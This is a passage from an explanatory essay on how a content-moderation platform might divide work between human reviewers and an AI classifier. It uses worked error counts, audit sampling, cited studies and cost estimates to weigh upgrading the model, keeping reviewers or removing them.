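The policy assumes that the AI is well calibrated. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that following whoever is completely certain is always safe, but only because a calibrated adviser who gives a probability of 100% can never be wrong. A real classifier can be wrong even when it gives a probability of 100%.

Suppose B assigns high confidence to 8,000 of 10,000 posts and makes 80 errors on them. It makes its other 420 errors on the remaining 2,000. If people review only those 2,000 and correct 60% of the errors, 168 remain. Adding the 80 errors in the unreviewed posts gives 248, far fewer than the 425 that inattentive reviewers leave when they check everything.

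Then users invent new slang, and B confidently marks another 100 threats as harmless. All of them stay online, and no reviewer sees them. Reviewers who catch 15% of errors would have stopped only about 15 of these threats, so automating the decision directly adds about 15 missed threats rather than 100. But those 15 catches could have alerted the platform to the slang. Recalibrating the classifier works only once the platform has labels that show the mistake.

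A random audit of the confident cases would supply them. If auditors check 2% of those cases, there is an 87% chance that they see at least one of the 100 threats. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a platform with such checks built in. It uses experts' evaluations to automate as much work as possible while controlling the error rate among the answers it releases. A stricter limit on errors requires many more checks. If experts find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen answers, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would have to check 3,000 and find none.

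### Should the platform use a weaker model?

If reviewers are more attentive when a classifier is worse, a platform might keep a worse one on purpose. The usual evidence for this effect on attention is Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment, which supports it only weakly.

Judging whether it makes sense requires comparing the upgraded process with the old process, the model alone and people alone. In the invented example, people alone make 700 errors. In every row below, reviewers correct 60% of A's errors and 15% of B's, and only how often they wrongly override the model changes.

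| Correct verdicts that reviewers spoil | A with reviewers | B with reviewers | B alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None with either classifier | 400 | 425 | 500 | Keep A |
| 2% with A, 0.5% with B | 580 | 473 | 500 | Upgrade and keep the reviewers |
| 2% with both | 580 | 615 | 500 | Upgrade and remove the reviewers |

A platform could not choose between these options from the correction rates alone. Even in the first row, keeping A is best only until the platform can raise the correction rate with B above 20%.

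Deliberately making a model worse is harder to defend than delaying an upgrade, because some of the added errors will get past reviewers and affect real people. Planted errors can keep reviewers alert without that harm. The fact-checking study also doesn't support the idea that people do better with less informative AI. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the AI's exact probabilities with a rough three-level signal, accuracy was 72.5%, about the same as with the full information. With no information from the AI, it fell to 68.9%. Participants worked for less than an hour, though, so the study can't show how months of using a very reliable AI would affect their attention.

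A model can also be more useful to its reviewers without being less accurate. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know which work to check. If all 500 of B's errors fell among 1,000 posts in one dialect, reviewers could check just those posts. Half of the verdicts on them would be wrong, and the accuracy bonus needed to motivate careful checking would drop from $2.50 to 25 cents. Moehring suggested to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that training the AI on information reviewers lack could also help.

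### Should the platform remove the reviewer?

The case for removing reviewers gets stronger as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues combined their 2024 measurements of people with answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which could search the web. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. They predict that people who saw the model's probability for every statement would classify only 83.0% correctly. The best division of work would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but it would be less than half a percentage point more accurate than the model alone.

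Nobody has tested those predictions on people, and they depend on people responding to the new model's probabilities as they did to the old one's. The answer key also contains wrong or ambiguous labels, which accounted for 12 of the 20 apparent model errors that the researchers checked. The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might contribute more than they did.

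For ordinary posts, the moderation platform could reasonably remove the reviewers if B makes fewer errors alone than with them, and its remaining errors do little harm. The platform would still need people to handle appeals and audit a sample of decisions, and one manager who answers for the error rate and can switch B off. This arrangement could provide more accountability than a reviewer who approves thousands of verdicts and takes the blame for the bad ones. The platform can't remove the reviewers where the law requires human oversight.

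Averages can hide rare but severe errors. With the classifier that is wrong on 0.1% of posts, paying for careful review through planted errors is worthwhile only if the average error costs more than about $460. If every error costs $100, it isn't worthwhile. But if one error in 100 is a missed threat that costs $50,000, the average rises to about $600. Review is then worthwhile if reviewers catch those threats as often as other errors, which the rare-target effect makes doubtful.

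It would be better to choose cases for review by possible harm as well as the classifier's confidence. If the classifier gives a 99.9% chance that a post is not a real threat, and missing a real threat costs $50,000, leaving the post up unchecked has an expected cost of $50, which easily justifies a few minutes of review.
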